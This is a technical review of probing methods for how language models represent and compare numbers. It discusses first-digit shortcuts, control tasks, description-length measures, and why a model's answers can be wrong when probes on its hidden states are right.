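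In a real transformer, the combination will rarely be exactly zero, because attention and the rescaling steps mix the two numbers in other ways. A control can estimate this background by replacing 580 and 600 with 680 and 700. This keeps the same spacing but makes the second number the larger one in all four pairs, so a two-valued comparison also cancels. If the original combination is consistently much larger than the control, and points in a similar direction for many sets of numbers, the hidden state contains more than two separate sizes or a graded difference, since both of those would cancel.

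## Shortcuts a comparison probe can exploit, and the controls against them

A comparison probe can score well without being able to tell 570 from 580. In most pairs of numbers the first digits differ, so a probe that uses only those digits is right almost as often as one that uses them all. The accuracy of a shortcut like this depends on how the researcher chose the pairs, and for simple shortcuts it is easy to calculate.

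### First digits and lengths

Suppose two numbers have the same length, and each is equally likely to be any number of that length. Their first digits differ with probability 8/9, and the number with the larger first digit is then the larger one. In the remaining 1/9 of pairs, a rule based only on first digits has to guess. Its accuracy is

8/9 + (1/9 × 1/2) = 17/18 ≈ 94.4%

A linear probe can compare the first digits by subtracting one from the other if the hidden state encodes both on an even scale. It can also use the second digits by adding their difference to ten times the first-digit difference. Only one pair in 90 has the same first two digits, so this two-digit rule is right 99.4% of the time.

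A whole number with more digits is always larger than one with fewer, so a rule based on length fails only when the lengths match. If each number is equally likely to have any length from two to nine digits, the lengths match in one pair in eight. If every number below a billion is equally likely, they match in about 82% of pairs, because 90% of those numbers have nine digits.

| How the numbers are spread | Rule | Accuracy |
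|---|---|---|
| Same length, evenly within it | First digit | 94.4% |
| Same length, evenly within it | First two digits | 99.4% |
| Two to nine digits, each length equally likely | Length | 93.8% |
| Two to nine digits, each length equally likely | Length, then first digit | 99.3% |
| Evenly over all numbers below a billion | Length | 59.1% |
| Evenly over all numbers below a billion | Length, then first digit | 95.5% |

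Yuchi and colleagues write that they generated 1,400 pairs "for each digit length", which suggests that both numbers in a pair are equally long. However, one of the solved examples in their few-shot prompt compares 20834 with 6.5 × 10^3, which is a digit shorter. Their paper does not give the distribution of numbers within each length. If the numbers in each pair are equally long and evenly distributed within that length, the first-digit rule scores 94.4%, which is within sampling error of their probes for Llama 3.1 (94.81%) and OLMo-2 (93.50%). If the numbers are instead evenly distributed on a logarithmic scale, low first digits are more common, so more pairs tie on the first digit and the rule scores 91.7%.

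Pairing numbers of equal length also makes scientific notation much easier to handle. To compare 5.7 × 10^2 with 580, a probe can compare 5.7 with 5.80 and ignore the exponent, because the exponent always matches the length of the other number. High accuracy on such pairs is therefore not evidence that the model has combined a number's leading digits with its exponent.

The overall accuracies do limit how much the first-digit rule can explain. About 178 of the 1,600 test pairs would share a first digit, and on those the rule is at chance. Even if all of a probe's errors fell on these pairs, its accuracy on them could not be lower than this:

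| Model | Errors in 1,600 | Lowest possible accuracy on pairs that share a first digit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 90% |
| Llama-2-7B | 25 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42 | 76% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 57 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 70 | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83 | 53% |
| OLMo-2-1124-7B | 104 | 42% |

If the assumption about the pairs is right, the probes for the first four models must therefore use more than the first digit of each number. For Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2, overall accuracy doesn't show whether the probes do. None of the seven probes beats the two-digit rule's 99.4% accuracy, so a probe could reach any of these scores without using a third digit.

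Accuracy on close pairs is a limited check against the first-digit rule, because many close pairs, such as 590 and 610, have different first digits. On pairs with a log2 ratio below 0.2, the rule is still right about 71% of the time. The probe for Qwen3-8B must get at least 93% of these pairs right, well above the rule's accuracy. The lower bound for OLMo-2 is 59%, so its probe may do no better than the rule.

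Hindupur and colleagues used only pairs with different leading digits, so comparing the first digits always gives the right answer in their dataset. The model correctly answered all 8,010 ordered pairs of distinct two-digit numbers, including pairs such as 51 and 58, so it must use the second digit when the first digits match. But the comparison probe was never trained or tested on such pairs, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it works on them. Some evidence comes from individual neurons, which Hindupur and colleagues recorded over a grid of numbers spaced four apart, without restricting the leading digits. They describe neurons in layer 15 that capture which number is larger nearly perfectly.

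A probe can also exploit a shortcut when numbers are written as words. In Marks and Tegmark's statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", the tens words differ in 1,620 of the 1,980 statements. A rule that compares only the tens words, and guesses when they match, gets 90.9% right.

### How many labels a linear probe can memorise

A probe with thousands of weights can also fit its training examples without finding any rule at all. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how often this is possible. Take n points in d dimensions in general position, which means roughly that no unlucky alignments occur among them, and label each one by a coin toss. The probability that some linear boundary separates the two labels perfectly is

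P = 2^−(n−1) × Σ C(n−1, k), summed over k from 0 to d

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1. This equals the probability of at most d heads in n−1 coin tosses, and it is exactly one half when n = 2(d + 1). A linear classifier can therefore usually fit random labels on up to about twice as many examples as it has weights.

Yuchi and colleagues trained probes on 8,000 prompts, and most of their models have hidden states with 4,096 entries. At that width, the formula gives a probability of about 98% that an unpenalised probe could fit random labels for all 8,000 prompts perfectly. The probability falls to practically zero at 3,584 entries, the width of Qwen2.5-7B, although the probe could still fit most of the labels. In practice the L2 penalty makes memorising harder, because real hidden states vary mainly in a few directions and a perfect fit would need very large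 weights in the others.

Training accuracy is therefore almost no evidence here, and the argument has to rely on held-out accuracy. Hindupur and colleagues had this problem in a related procedure, where they fitted a direction along which to change the model's answer. A direction fitted on 16 examples worked on all 16 but on only 68.8% of new ones, so they used 128 examples.

### Control tasks

Held-out accuracy protects against memorised labels only if the test examples are really new. Words are not. A part-of-speech probe sees "the" thousands of times in training and meets it again in the test set, so it can do well partly by remembering which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe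 can learn this task only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is then the difference between two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang trained a linear probe on hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model. It scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on randomly assigned ones, and the gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units gained 0.1 points on the real task but scored 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. Linear probes were the most selective that Hewitt and Liang tested, but the 71.2% score shows that they can still memorise many random labels. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, because the results depend on the probe's own ability as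 well as on the representation.

Their remedies were a narrower probe, a stronger penalty and fewer training examples. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably help. A two-class linear probe has a single weight vector and can't be made narrower, so only the penalty and the number of training pairs can be adjusted.

A control that labels each number pair by a coin toss can't measure a probe's capacity if each pair occurs only once. No probe can predict the random label of a new pair, so accuracy will be about 50% whatever the capacity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a similar control on small networks trained on tasks such as parity (whether a sequence contains an even number of ones). Its probes scored at least 99.97% on the real parity labels and between 49.8% and 50.2% on labels shuffled across sequences. This is a good check that nothing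 leaks from the training set into the test set, but it doesn't measure how much a probe could learn about items that recur.

In number comparison the recurring items are the numbers, so the random assignment should apply to them. One design for two-digit numbers is to shuffle all 90 into a random order and label each pair by which number comes later in it. Suppose 12 lands in place 63, 47 in place 8, 58 in place 71 and 90 in place 20:

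| Pair | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 47) | Second is larger | First comes later |
| (58, 90) | Second is larger | First comes later |
| (47, 90) | Second is larger | Second comes later |

The control uses a shuffled order of the numbers but has the same form as the real task. Swapping the two numbers flips the label, and if one number comes after a second and the second after a third, the first comes after the third. If the hidden state identifies both numbers, a linear probe can solve the control by giving each number a score and comparing the two scores. With 1,600 training prompts, as in the study by Hindupur and colleagues, each number appears in each position about 18 times, which may well be enough to estimate its score. If the probe did almost as well on the shuffled order as on the real one, its success on the real one would be little evidence of how the model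 arranges numbers.

A probe that reads only first digits would still have high selectivity against this control, because it is 94.4% accurate on real pairs of equal length but does poorly on a shuffled order. High selectivity may therefore mean only that the hidden states encode something that correlates with which number is larger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the hidden states genuinely encode the property, which is too strong a conclusion for number pairs.

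A better control for a known cue preserves the cue's relation to the labels and removes any other. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Success depends partly on how early in the chain the state comes, so a probe could score well just by recovering its position. One of the paper's two controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers it studied beat this control. Their AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, was higher by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

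The same idea works for first digits. A researcher can group the pairs by their two first digits and shuffle the labels within each group. Shuffling changes nothing in the group with first digits 5 and 7, where every label is "second is larger", but it makes the labels random in the group with 5 and 5. The best possible control accuracy is then 94.4%, so a real probe can score at most 5.6 points above that limit, and any such gain must come from later digits. On the same assumption about the pairs, if the control probes reached the limit, the probe for Qwen3-8B would score about 4.4 points above its control, and the one for OLMo-2 would gain nothing.

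*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its method, which probes a model through prompts, scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, which made it look unselective, but its other tests indicated the opposite. The paper argues that if the probe alone were responsible, it should learn the random task from any representation. Hewitt and Liang's results support this objection, because the same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task in ELMo's first layer and 65.2% in the second, a difference that can only come from the layers. For numbers, high accuracy on the shuffled order would mean both that the probe can store separate scores for many numbers and that the hidden state makes individual numbers easy to identify.

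### Untrained models and description length

Another baseline is an untrained model with the same architecture and tokenizer but random weights. Whatever a probe can decode from it does not depend on the model's training. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3% on an untrained version of ELMo's layers and 96.6% on the trained second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 points in the untrained model and 31.4 in the trained layer, so the probe on the untrained model depended more on recognising words. Comparing accuracy alone would therefore understate what training added.

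Two random-weight baselines are worth running for number comparison. Randomizing every weight shows how well a probe can do with the digits alone. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing only the layers above them shows what the trained layers add, since the embeddings may already encode numbers well. Random attention would probably make it hard to tell at the end of the prompt which number came first, so a comparison probe there might do badly even if a magnitude probe at each number did well.

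Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, argue that accuracy is the wrong thing to compare in the first place. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the hidden states make the labels easy to predict, she needs few bits. The simplest way to count them is the online code. Alice sends a first block of labels at full cost, both sides fit the same probe to it, Alice uses that probe's predictions to encode the next block, and they refit on everything sent so far. With K classes and block boundaries at t1, t2 and so on up to tS = n, the total is

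L = t1 log2 K − Σ log2 P_i(labels of block i+1)

where P_i is the probability given by the probe fitted to the first t_i labels, and the sum runs over i from 1 to S − 1. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well has a high total, even if it ends up accurate.

Suppose we want to send 8,000 comparison labels, which would take 8,000 bits without a probe. If a probe predicts at chance for the first 64 labels and then requires 0.2 bits per label, the total is about 1,650 bits. If a second probe predicts at chance for the first 2,000 labels before reaching the same 0.2 bits per label, the total is 3,200 bits. Both probes would have the same held-out accuracy after training.

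Voita and Titov tested the measure on Hewitt and Liang's parts of speech, with a probe that had two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Thousand bits, real | Thousand bits, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. Between two random seeds, the more accurate layer switched from the first to the second, while the code lengths kept the same order. Code length also separated trained from untrained models. On a second part-of-speech dataset, first-layer accuracy was 97.8% with the trained model and 95.7% with the untrained one, but the tags took about 50% more bits to encode with the untrained model.

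Description length can also reveal that a probe relies on a first-digit rule. Even a probe that applied the rule perfectly from the start would need one bit for each pair with a shared first digit, or about 889 bits for 8,000 labels. A probe that compared every digit could come much closer to zero. This difference in bits is large even though the two probes differ by less than six points in accuracy. To measure description length, a researcher who already has the hidden states only needs to refit the probe on growing subsets of the training data.

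### Withheld numbers

A random split of the prompts puts new pairs in the test set, but not new numbers. Hindupur and colleagues made 1,000 pairs from only 90 two-digit numbers, so nearly every number in the test set must also have appeared in training. A probe that had memorised a score for each number would pass this test.

A researcher can rule out a memorised order by withholding numbers instead of pairs. With 18 of the 90 set aside, the other 72 give 5,112 ordered pairs for training and the 18 give 306 for testing. The 2,592 pairs that mix the two sets are excluded. A memorised order of the training numbers doesn't help with the test pairs, so accuracy on them shows whether the probe reads something that the numbers share. First digits still recur, since a probe that wasn't trained on 57 will have been trained on 51 and 58. A stricter version withholds every number that begins with 5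 and tests whether the probe can place the fifties between the forties and the sixties.

The dataset of Yuchi and colleagues partly tests probes on unseen numbers, by accident. If the numbers are spread evenly, about 1,000 training pairs of each length contain nearly all the two-digit numbers, but only about 20% of the four-digit numbers and 2% of the five-digit ones. Most of the longer numbers in the test set therefore do not appear in training. Probe accuracy did not fall with length, so memorising individual numbers cannot explain the probes' success. Memorised values for the nine possible first digits could still explain part of it.

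### New templates, notations and lengths

A probe can also depend on the format of the prompt. Yuchi and colleagues used one template throughout and write that they should have varied it. All their exponents are also positive, so no pair contains a number such as 3 × 10^−3. Researchers can test for such dependence by fitting the probe on one wording and applying it to another, fitting it on cross-notation pairs and applying it to ordinary ones, and fitting it on numbers of two to five digits and applying it to numbers of six to nine. Pairs of mixed lengths are also useful, because a probe that ignores the exponent will fail on them, for example by ranking 9.1 × 10^2 above 5,800.

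When a probe trained on one number format fails on another, the failure is hard to interpret. Magnitude probes fitted to one notation did poorly on the other even though a single probe could decode both, and a comparison probe could fail in the same way. Training on several formats and testing on an unseen one addresses this problem. Štefánik and colleagues claim that a model's representations of numbers are universal across its hidden states and kinds of context, which would make success on a new format more likely. But their claim is about single numbers and may not extend to the relation between two.

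Pairs that share many leading digits are the hardest for a rule that compares only the first few digits. A researcher can build test sets in which the numbers share zero, one, two or more leading digits, and report accuracy for each. If a probe scores 98% with one shared digit and 50% with two, it uses only the first two digits. This is hard to see in overall accuracy, because only one random pair in 90 shares its first two digits.

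### What the number studies tested

Of these controls, the two main studies of comparison probes ran only a few:

| Control | Yuchi and colleagues | Hindupur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Probes at tokens that cannot contain a number's size | No | Yes |
| Control task with random labels | No | No |
| Untrained model | No | No |
| Description length | No | No |
| Withheld numbers | Not by design, but most long ones are new | No |
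| New template or notation for the comparison probe | No | No |
| Accuracy by number of digits | Yes | No, two digits only |
| Pairs that share a first digit | Not reported separately | Excluded |

Zhu, Dai and Sui came closest to a control tailored to number comparison when they trained probes to predict random numbers of the same length as the real ones, but their probes predicted a number's size, not which of two numbers was larger. Limited compute is a weak reason for leaving out such controls, because *Model Internal Sleuthing* ran Hewitt and Liang's control on several models. These included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Hindupur and colleagues studied, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the seven models that Yuchi and colleagues probed.

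The most useful addition would be to report results separately for pairs that share a first digit, which Yuchi and colleagues could do with their existing predictions. The random-order control matters more for two-digit numbers, because the set is small enough that a probe could plausibly memorise it.

### When a simple probe is too simple

Yonatan Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2022) collects the general objections to probing. A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, and it depends on the classifier as well as the model. A probe finds correlations, which do not show that the model uses the information it encodes, and it can find only the properties that someone thought to label. Belinkov also distinguishes the task a researcher wants to study from the dataset used to represent it. This distinction matters for number comparison because, in eight out of nine random pairs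 of equal length, comparing the first digits is enough to identify the larger number.

Most of these controls favour simple probes, but a transformer's MLP blocks are nonlinear, so a model can use information that no weighted sum can extract. Hewitt and Liang found signs of this when they probed for grammatical links between words. A probe limited to products of pairs of hidden-state entries reached 89.0% accuracy, and one with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. They concluded that the simpler probe could not extract some of the information about sentence structure, and that a researcher might reasonably choose the more complex one for this task. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, linear probes for a word's dictionary form became much less accurate in later layers. Probes with a hidden layer declined less, because much of the information was still there in a form that linear probes could not extract.

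For numbers, the evidence so far mostly favors simple probes. Zhu, Dai and Sui found no clear benefit from using a small neural network to decode sizes. A useful check is to repeat the analysis with a nonlinear probe, as *Refit the Probe* did for one of its analyses, though it did not study number comparison. Its nonlinear probe did slightly better where the linear probe already worked and no better where the linear probe had failed.

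A more powerful probe can also compute more of the answer itself. On prompts that mix "greater" and "less", a linear probe for the answer Yes cannot exceed 75% accuracy if the hidden state encodes only which number is larger and which word the prompt uses. A probe with a hidden layer can reach 100% by combining the two, even if the model never does.

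## Why a model can answer wrongly when the probe is right

Seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were right 50% to 70% of the time when asked to name the larger of two numbers, such as 5.7 × 10^2 and 580. Linear probes on their hidden states were right on more than 93% of the same pairs. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that the models encode more about numbers than their answers show. But the probes had much more help with the task than the models, and some models gave nearly the same kind of answer whatever the numbers were.

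### The size of the gap

The table sets each model's answers beside its probe. The last column is a lower bound calculated from the other two.

| Model | Answers correct | Probe correct | Lowest possible probe accuracy on pairs the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.00% | 98.88% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.19% | 97.38% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.81% | 95.62% | 90% |
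| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.06% | 94.81% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-1124-7B | 53.44% | 93.50% | 86% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.81% | 98.44% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 50.00% | 96.44% | 93% |

OLMo-2 answered 745 of the 1,600 test pairs wrongly, and its probe made 104 mistakes. Even if all 104 were on pairs the model also got wrong, the probe would still have been right on 86% of those 745 pairs. So the model's wrong answers can't be explained by hidden states that lack information about which number is larger.

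GPT-4.1 answered 94.19% of the pairs correctly and GPT-4.1-mini 92.12%, about as well as the small models' probes. OpenAI does not release their weights, so Yuchi and colleagues could not probe the models, and these results don't show whether a larger model has a similar gap.

Similar gaps are common in other tasks. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B to identify the capabilities that a query requires, with three labels per query. The probes got all three labels right for 94.02% of queries, while the model itself, given four examples, did so for 68.04%. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe trained only on prompts that a model had answered wrongly still found the right value 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

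A probe can also be accurate and have no bearing on the answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models chains of arithmetic steps, some of which contained a corrupted value. Probes detected the corruption almost perfectly, but the probes' output did not predict whether the final answer would be right.

### How much help each one had

The probe was trained on 8,000 labelled pairs, while the model had to infer the task and the answer format from one solved example. If both numbers in a pair are equally long, as the dataset description suggests, the probe also learned from the labels that it could ignore the exponents. A single example isn't enough for the model to infer that this is safe.

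The example itself misled some models. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always answered with the second number, which gives an accuracy of about 50% on any balanced set. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama-2 switched too, and always chose the position that held the right answer in the example. Mistral and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B did the same to a lesser extent, while OLMo-2 slightly preferred the second number either way. (The paper describes the original example as having its answer in second place, but the prompt it prints has the answer first. The switch is good evidence of copying in either case.)

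Llama-2 therefore has one of the largest gaps in the table, but its gap is the least informative about knowledge that a model can't express. Its answers did not depend on the numbers, so they would have been the same however well its hidden states encoded the comparison.

Every model improved as the prompt included more solved examples, up to about five, with answers alternating between first and second place. The preference for one position disappeared in Llama-2, Mistral and OLMo-2, but not in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so part of the original gap came from how the model was prompted. Yuchi and colleagues still emphasise the one-example results because they think comparing numbers should be an innate ability that needs as few examples as possible. That standard is reasonable for judging a model, but it makes the comparison with a trained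 probe uneven.

Two results fit their reading better. First, they report that language models compare numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. If that includes Llama-2 with the same kind of prompt, then it could answer this kind of question and copied a position only when the notations differed. Second, the small models stayed near chance on close pairs even with five examples, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini got 75% to 85% right. A misleading example can't explain errors that remain after five balanced ones. The probe for Qwen3-8B must also have done far better than chance on close pairs to reach its overall score, so these pairs are the strongest evidence that a model can encode the right answer without outputting it.

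Even then, the probe may have computed the answer itself by subtracting one encoded size from the other. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) has the same problem with arithmetic questions. Its probes often recovered the right result when the model had answered wrongly, but they could have learned to calculate it from the two numbers in the question. The paper concludes that the evidence does not fully justify the claim that the probes recover a clean representation of the correct answer.

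Wrong answers may also come from worse representations. Štefánik and colleagues found that in Llama 3.2 3B, probes recovered the correct result of a calculation less reliably when the model's answer was wrong. If Yuchi and colleagues' probes were also less accurate on pairs that the models got wrong, part of the failure would occur before the answer stage. The table's last column gives lower bounds on the probes' accuracy for those pairs, but does not rule out a difference from the pairs that the models got right.

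### Training the model on the same pairs

Comparing a model with its probe is fairer when both have trained on the same data. Yuchi and colleagues finetuned all seven models on the probes' 8,000 training pairs for three passes, using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Average answer accuracy rose from 57.33% to 91.61%. The probes on the original models averaged 96.44%, so the gap shrank from 39 points to about 5. The finetuned Llama 3.1 answered more accurately than the probe on the original Llama 3.1.

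They then repeated the finetuning with a second objective. They attached the comparison probe at 90% of the model's depth and trained both together on

total loss = language-modelling loss + β × probe loss

with β set to 0.02. The probe loss is the logistic loss for "first is larger". Because its gradient flows back into the model, training changes the hidden states so that a linear probe can read the comparison from them more easily. This is the reverse of ordinary probing, where the model stays frozen.

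| Model | Before | Finetuned | Finetuned with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.00% | 96.19% | 99.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.19% | 84.06% | 95.19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.81% | 86.69% | 89.69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.06% | 96.44% | 95.81% |
| OLMo-2-1124-7B | 53.44% | 87.75% | 90.25% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.81% | 94.44% | 94.56% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 50.00% | 95.69% | 99.31% |
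| Average | 57.33% | 91.61% | 94.83% |

The probe loss added 3.22 points on average and removed 38% of the remaining errors. About half of the total gain came from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B; without it, the average gain is 1.9 points. Llama 3.1 got worse by ten test prompts out of 1,600, and Llama-2 improved by two. Both differences could easily be chance.

Yuchi and colleagues take the gain as evidence that better internal knowledge causes better answers. The experiment can't rule out other explanations, because training changed both the hidden states and how the model uses them to answer. The probe loss also adds a very direct signal about each training pair. Its label is a single bit, whereas ordinary finetuning teaches the comparison through the tokens of the correct number, which differ from pair to pair. A model might learn faster from the added signal even if its representation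 of size was already sound.

A second objective with an unrelated label would show how much any added loss helps, and several runs with different random seeds would show how much the results vary. The search for the best settings also favoured the probe loss somewhat, since it covered 13 nonzero values of β and ten probe depths, while only the learning rate could be tuned without the loss. Adding a loss for predicting the sizes of the numbers in the same way did not help. Yuchi and colleagues presume this was because their probes could already read the sizes very accurately.

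### Early probes and later answers

The second argument for a causal link is a correlation. Yuchi and colleagues averaged the performance of each model's probes over the first three layers, where it is still low. Across the seven models, this average rose strongly with answer accuracy for both magnitude and comparison probes. They suggest that a model can make better use of information available early, because more layers remain to act on it.

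The probe accuracies in the first table, which do not come from those early layers, correlate much more weakly with answer accuracy. The correlation is 0.45, and with seven models it would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Llama-2 is the clearest exception, with the second-best probe and nearly the worst answers.

Seven models is a small sample, and the models aren't independent, since two derive from Llama 3.1 and two from the Qwen family. A newer model with more and better training data may both encode numbers well in its early layers and follow a one-example prompt well, without either causing the other. There is also a free choice of which layers to average, and with about 30 layers and only seven models, some group of layers could correlate well with the answers by chance.

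### A shifted threshold

A model can encode the right answer all the way to its output and still answer wrongly. For a Yes-or-No question, the model's choice depends on the margin

m = logit(Yes) − logit(No) = u·h

where h is the final hidden state and u is the unembedding direction for the two words. The model answers Yes when m is above zero. Suppose m is about 6 whenever the right answer is Yes and about 3 whenever it is No. The model then answers Yes every time and gets half the questions right, although the margin separates the two cases perfectly. Changing the threshold from 0 to 4.5 would correct every answer without any change to the hidden states.

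Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a model that behaves much like this. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. The model answered Yes to all of them. At ranking valid conclusions above invalid ones, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing. The model's own margin, which needs no training, reached 0.89. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

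A single new threshold, fitted on some logical structures and tested on others, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, raising it to 82%. The examples moved the average margin very close to zero and left the ranking of the questions largely unchanged, so in this model they helped mainly by removing a preference for Yes.

Villuri and colleagues use the probe and the margin together to tell apart three kinds of failure:

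| What has gone wrong | Probe | Margin | Would a new threshold help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is in the wrong place | Ranks well | Ranks well | Yes |
| The output does not read the information | Ranks well | Near chance | No |
| No linear probe can find the information | Near chance | Near chance | No |

A model can fail in more than one of these ways at once. In the 0.6B model, the probe ranked conclusions somewhat better than the margin did, so the output also lost a little information. In the 8B model, this difference almost disappeared. When the answers were arbitrary letters instead of Yes and No, a 4B model's margin ranked the conclusions almost exactly backwards, which no threshold can fix.

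Nobody can place the seven number-comparing models in this table yet, because Yuchi and colleagues report the models' answers but not how close the models came to answering differently. The models improve with balanced examples, as we would expect from a shifted threshold that favors one position instead of Yes. A researcher could test this by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to each of the two numbers as its full answer, and looking for a single correction that improves accuracy on new pairs. This is slightly harder than with Yes and No, because the two answers differ in token count and longer answers tend to get lower probabilities.

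### Decimals in Gemma-2-2B-IT

*Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs* makes the stronger claim that a model's last layer corrupts a comparison that earlier layers got right. The project took 15 hours and is unreviewed, so its results are best treated as leads.

Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, answered questions of the form "Is a > b?" and could say only Yes or No. It got 500 questions of each of six types: integers, decimals and strings, in pairs of equal or unequal length. The two decimals in a pair always had the same integer part. On integers and decimals, the model was almost always right when the correct answer was Yes. When the correct answer was No, it got 71% to 74% of the integer pairs right but only 5% to 15% of the decimal pairs.

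Five analyses of the hidden states followed:

- A plot of the last layer's hidden states along their two main directions of variation. For all the number types, though not for strings, Yes and No cases formed separate groups.
- A difference-of-means direction between Yes and No cases, for each layer and type of pair, and logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation.
- The projection onto the unembedding direction for Yes and No, on which accuracy peaked near layer 23 and had fallen by layer 25, the last.
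- Patching, in which activations from layer 24 replaced those in layer 25. Accuracy rose when the author replaced either the MLP activations or the whole residual stream at the end of the layer. Other replacements had no effect or did harm.
- Removal of the 50 neurons in the last layer, out of 9,216, that pushed the answer hardest in the wrong direction. Accuracy improved, and removing about ten already gave a good part of the gain. Choosing the neurons on one part of the data and testing on another gave similar results.

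The difference-of-means directions for most types of number pair were closely aligned, with cosines above 0.85. The exception was integers of unequal length, at about 0.6. The larger of two such integers nearly always has more digits, so the average Yes case differs from the average No case in length as well as size, and the direction includes both. This explains the low cosine more simply than the author's inference that the model partly uses length as a shortcut, though that is possible. The model was also no more accurate on integers of unequal length (about 85%) than on those of equal length (about 86%), although a length rule would get every unequal pair right.

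The high cosines are just as hard to interpret, because every question used the same wording. The shared direction may encode the comparison or only the answer the model is about to give.

### Corruption or a preference for Yes

The author interprets these results to mean that the last layer corrupts the model's knowledge of which number is larger. A bias toward answering Yes that leaves this knowledge intact would also explain much of the evidence.

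Some information about which number is larger still reaches the output. On decimals of unequal length, the model answered No about 37 times, and every one of those answers was right. If its answers had been unrelated to the numbers, the chance of all of them being right would have been far below one in a million. The average margin must therefore have been lower when the right answer was No, but still above zero.

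A rough calculation shows how much a new threshold might recover. Suppose that the margins for Yes cases and No cases are both normally distributed with the same spread. An accuracy of 15% on No cases puts their average margin 1.04 standard deviations above zero. For the Yes cases, there were no errors in 254 prompts. An error rate of one in 254 would put their average 2.66 standard deviations above zero. The two averages are then 1.62 apart, and a threshold midway between them would give an accuracy of

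Φ(1.62 / 2) ≈ 79%

The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| Pairs | Correct when the answer is Yes | Correct when the answer is No | Overall | Estimate with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimals, unequal length | 100% | 15% | 58% | 79% |
| Decimals, equal length | 100% | 5% | 50% | 69% |
| Integers, unequal length | 99% | 71% | 85% | 93% |
| Integers, equal length | 99% | 74% | 86% | 93% |

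The estimates for decimals depend on the far tail of the distribution, so they could be far off. For comparison, the study reports 80% to 90% accuracy from the layers just before the last. A new threshold might therefore recover most of the accuracy that the last layer seems to lose, at least for integers and for decimals of unequal length.

The accuracy peak near layer 23 could also be an effect of the threshold. The average projection onto the Yes-minus-No direction moved steeply towards Yes in layers 15 to 19, returned to neutral by layer 23, and then moved slightly towards Yes again. Accuracy was therefore highest where the preference for Yes was smallest, and it would have risen and fallen this way even if the ranking of the prompts had stayed the same throughout these layers. The AUC at each layer would show whether this is the case, because it does not depend on the threshold. If the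 AUC stays high through layer 25, the last layer has only shifted the margins, but if it drops there, that layer has destroyed information.

The patching results fit both accounts. If the last MLP block added a constant bias towards Yes, it would lower accuracy on decimals even without changing the ranking, and replacing the block would raise accuracy.

The neurons that the author removed are better evidence for corruption. Each neuron's score was its contribution to the Yes-minus-No margin, with the sign flipped when the right answer was No. A neuron that pushed equally hard towards Yes on every prompt would help on about half the prompts and hurt on the rest, so its score would be close to zero if the author averaged over all the prompts. A neuron with a strongly harmful score must push harder towards Yes when the right answer is No than when it is Yes, and changing the threshold can't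 undo that. But removing such neurons could also reduce the average push towards Yes, so the gain in accuracy may have come from either effect.

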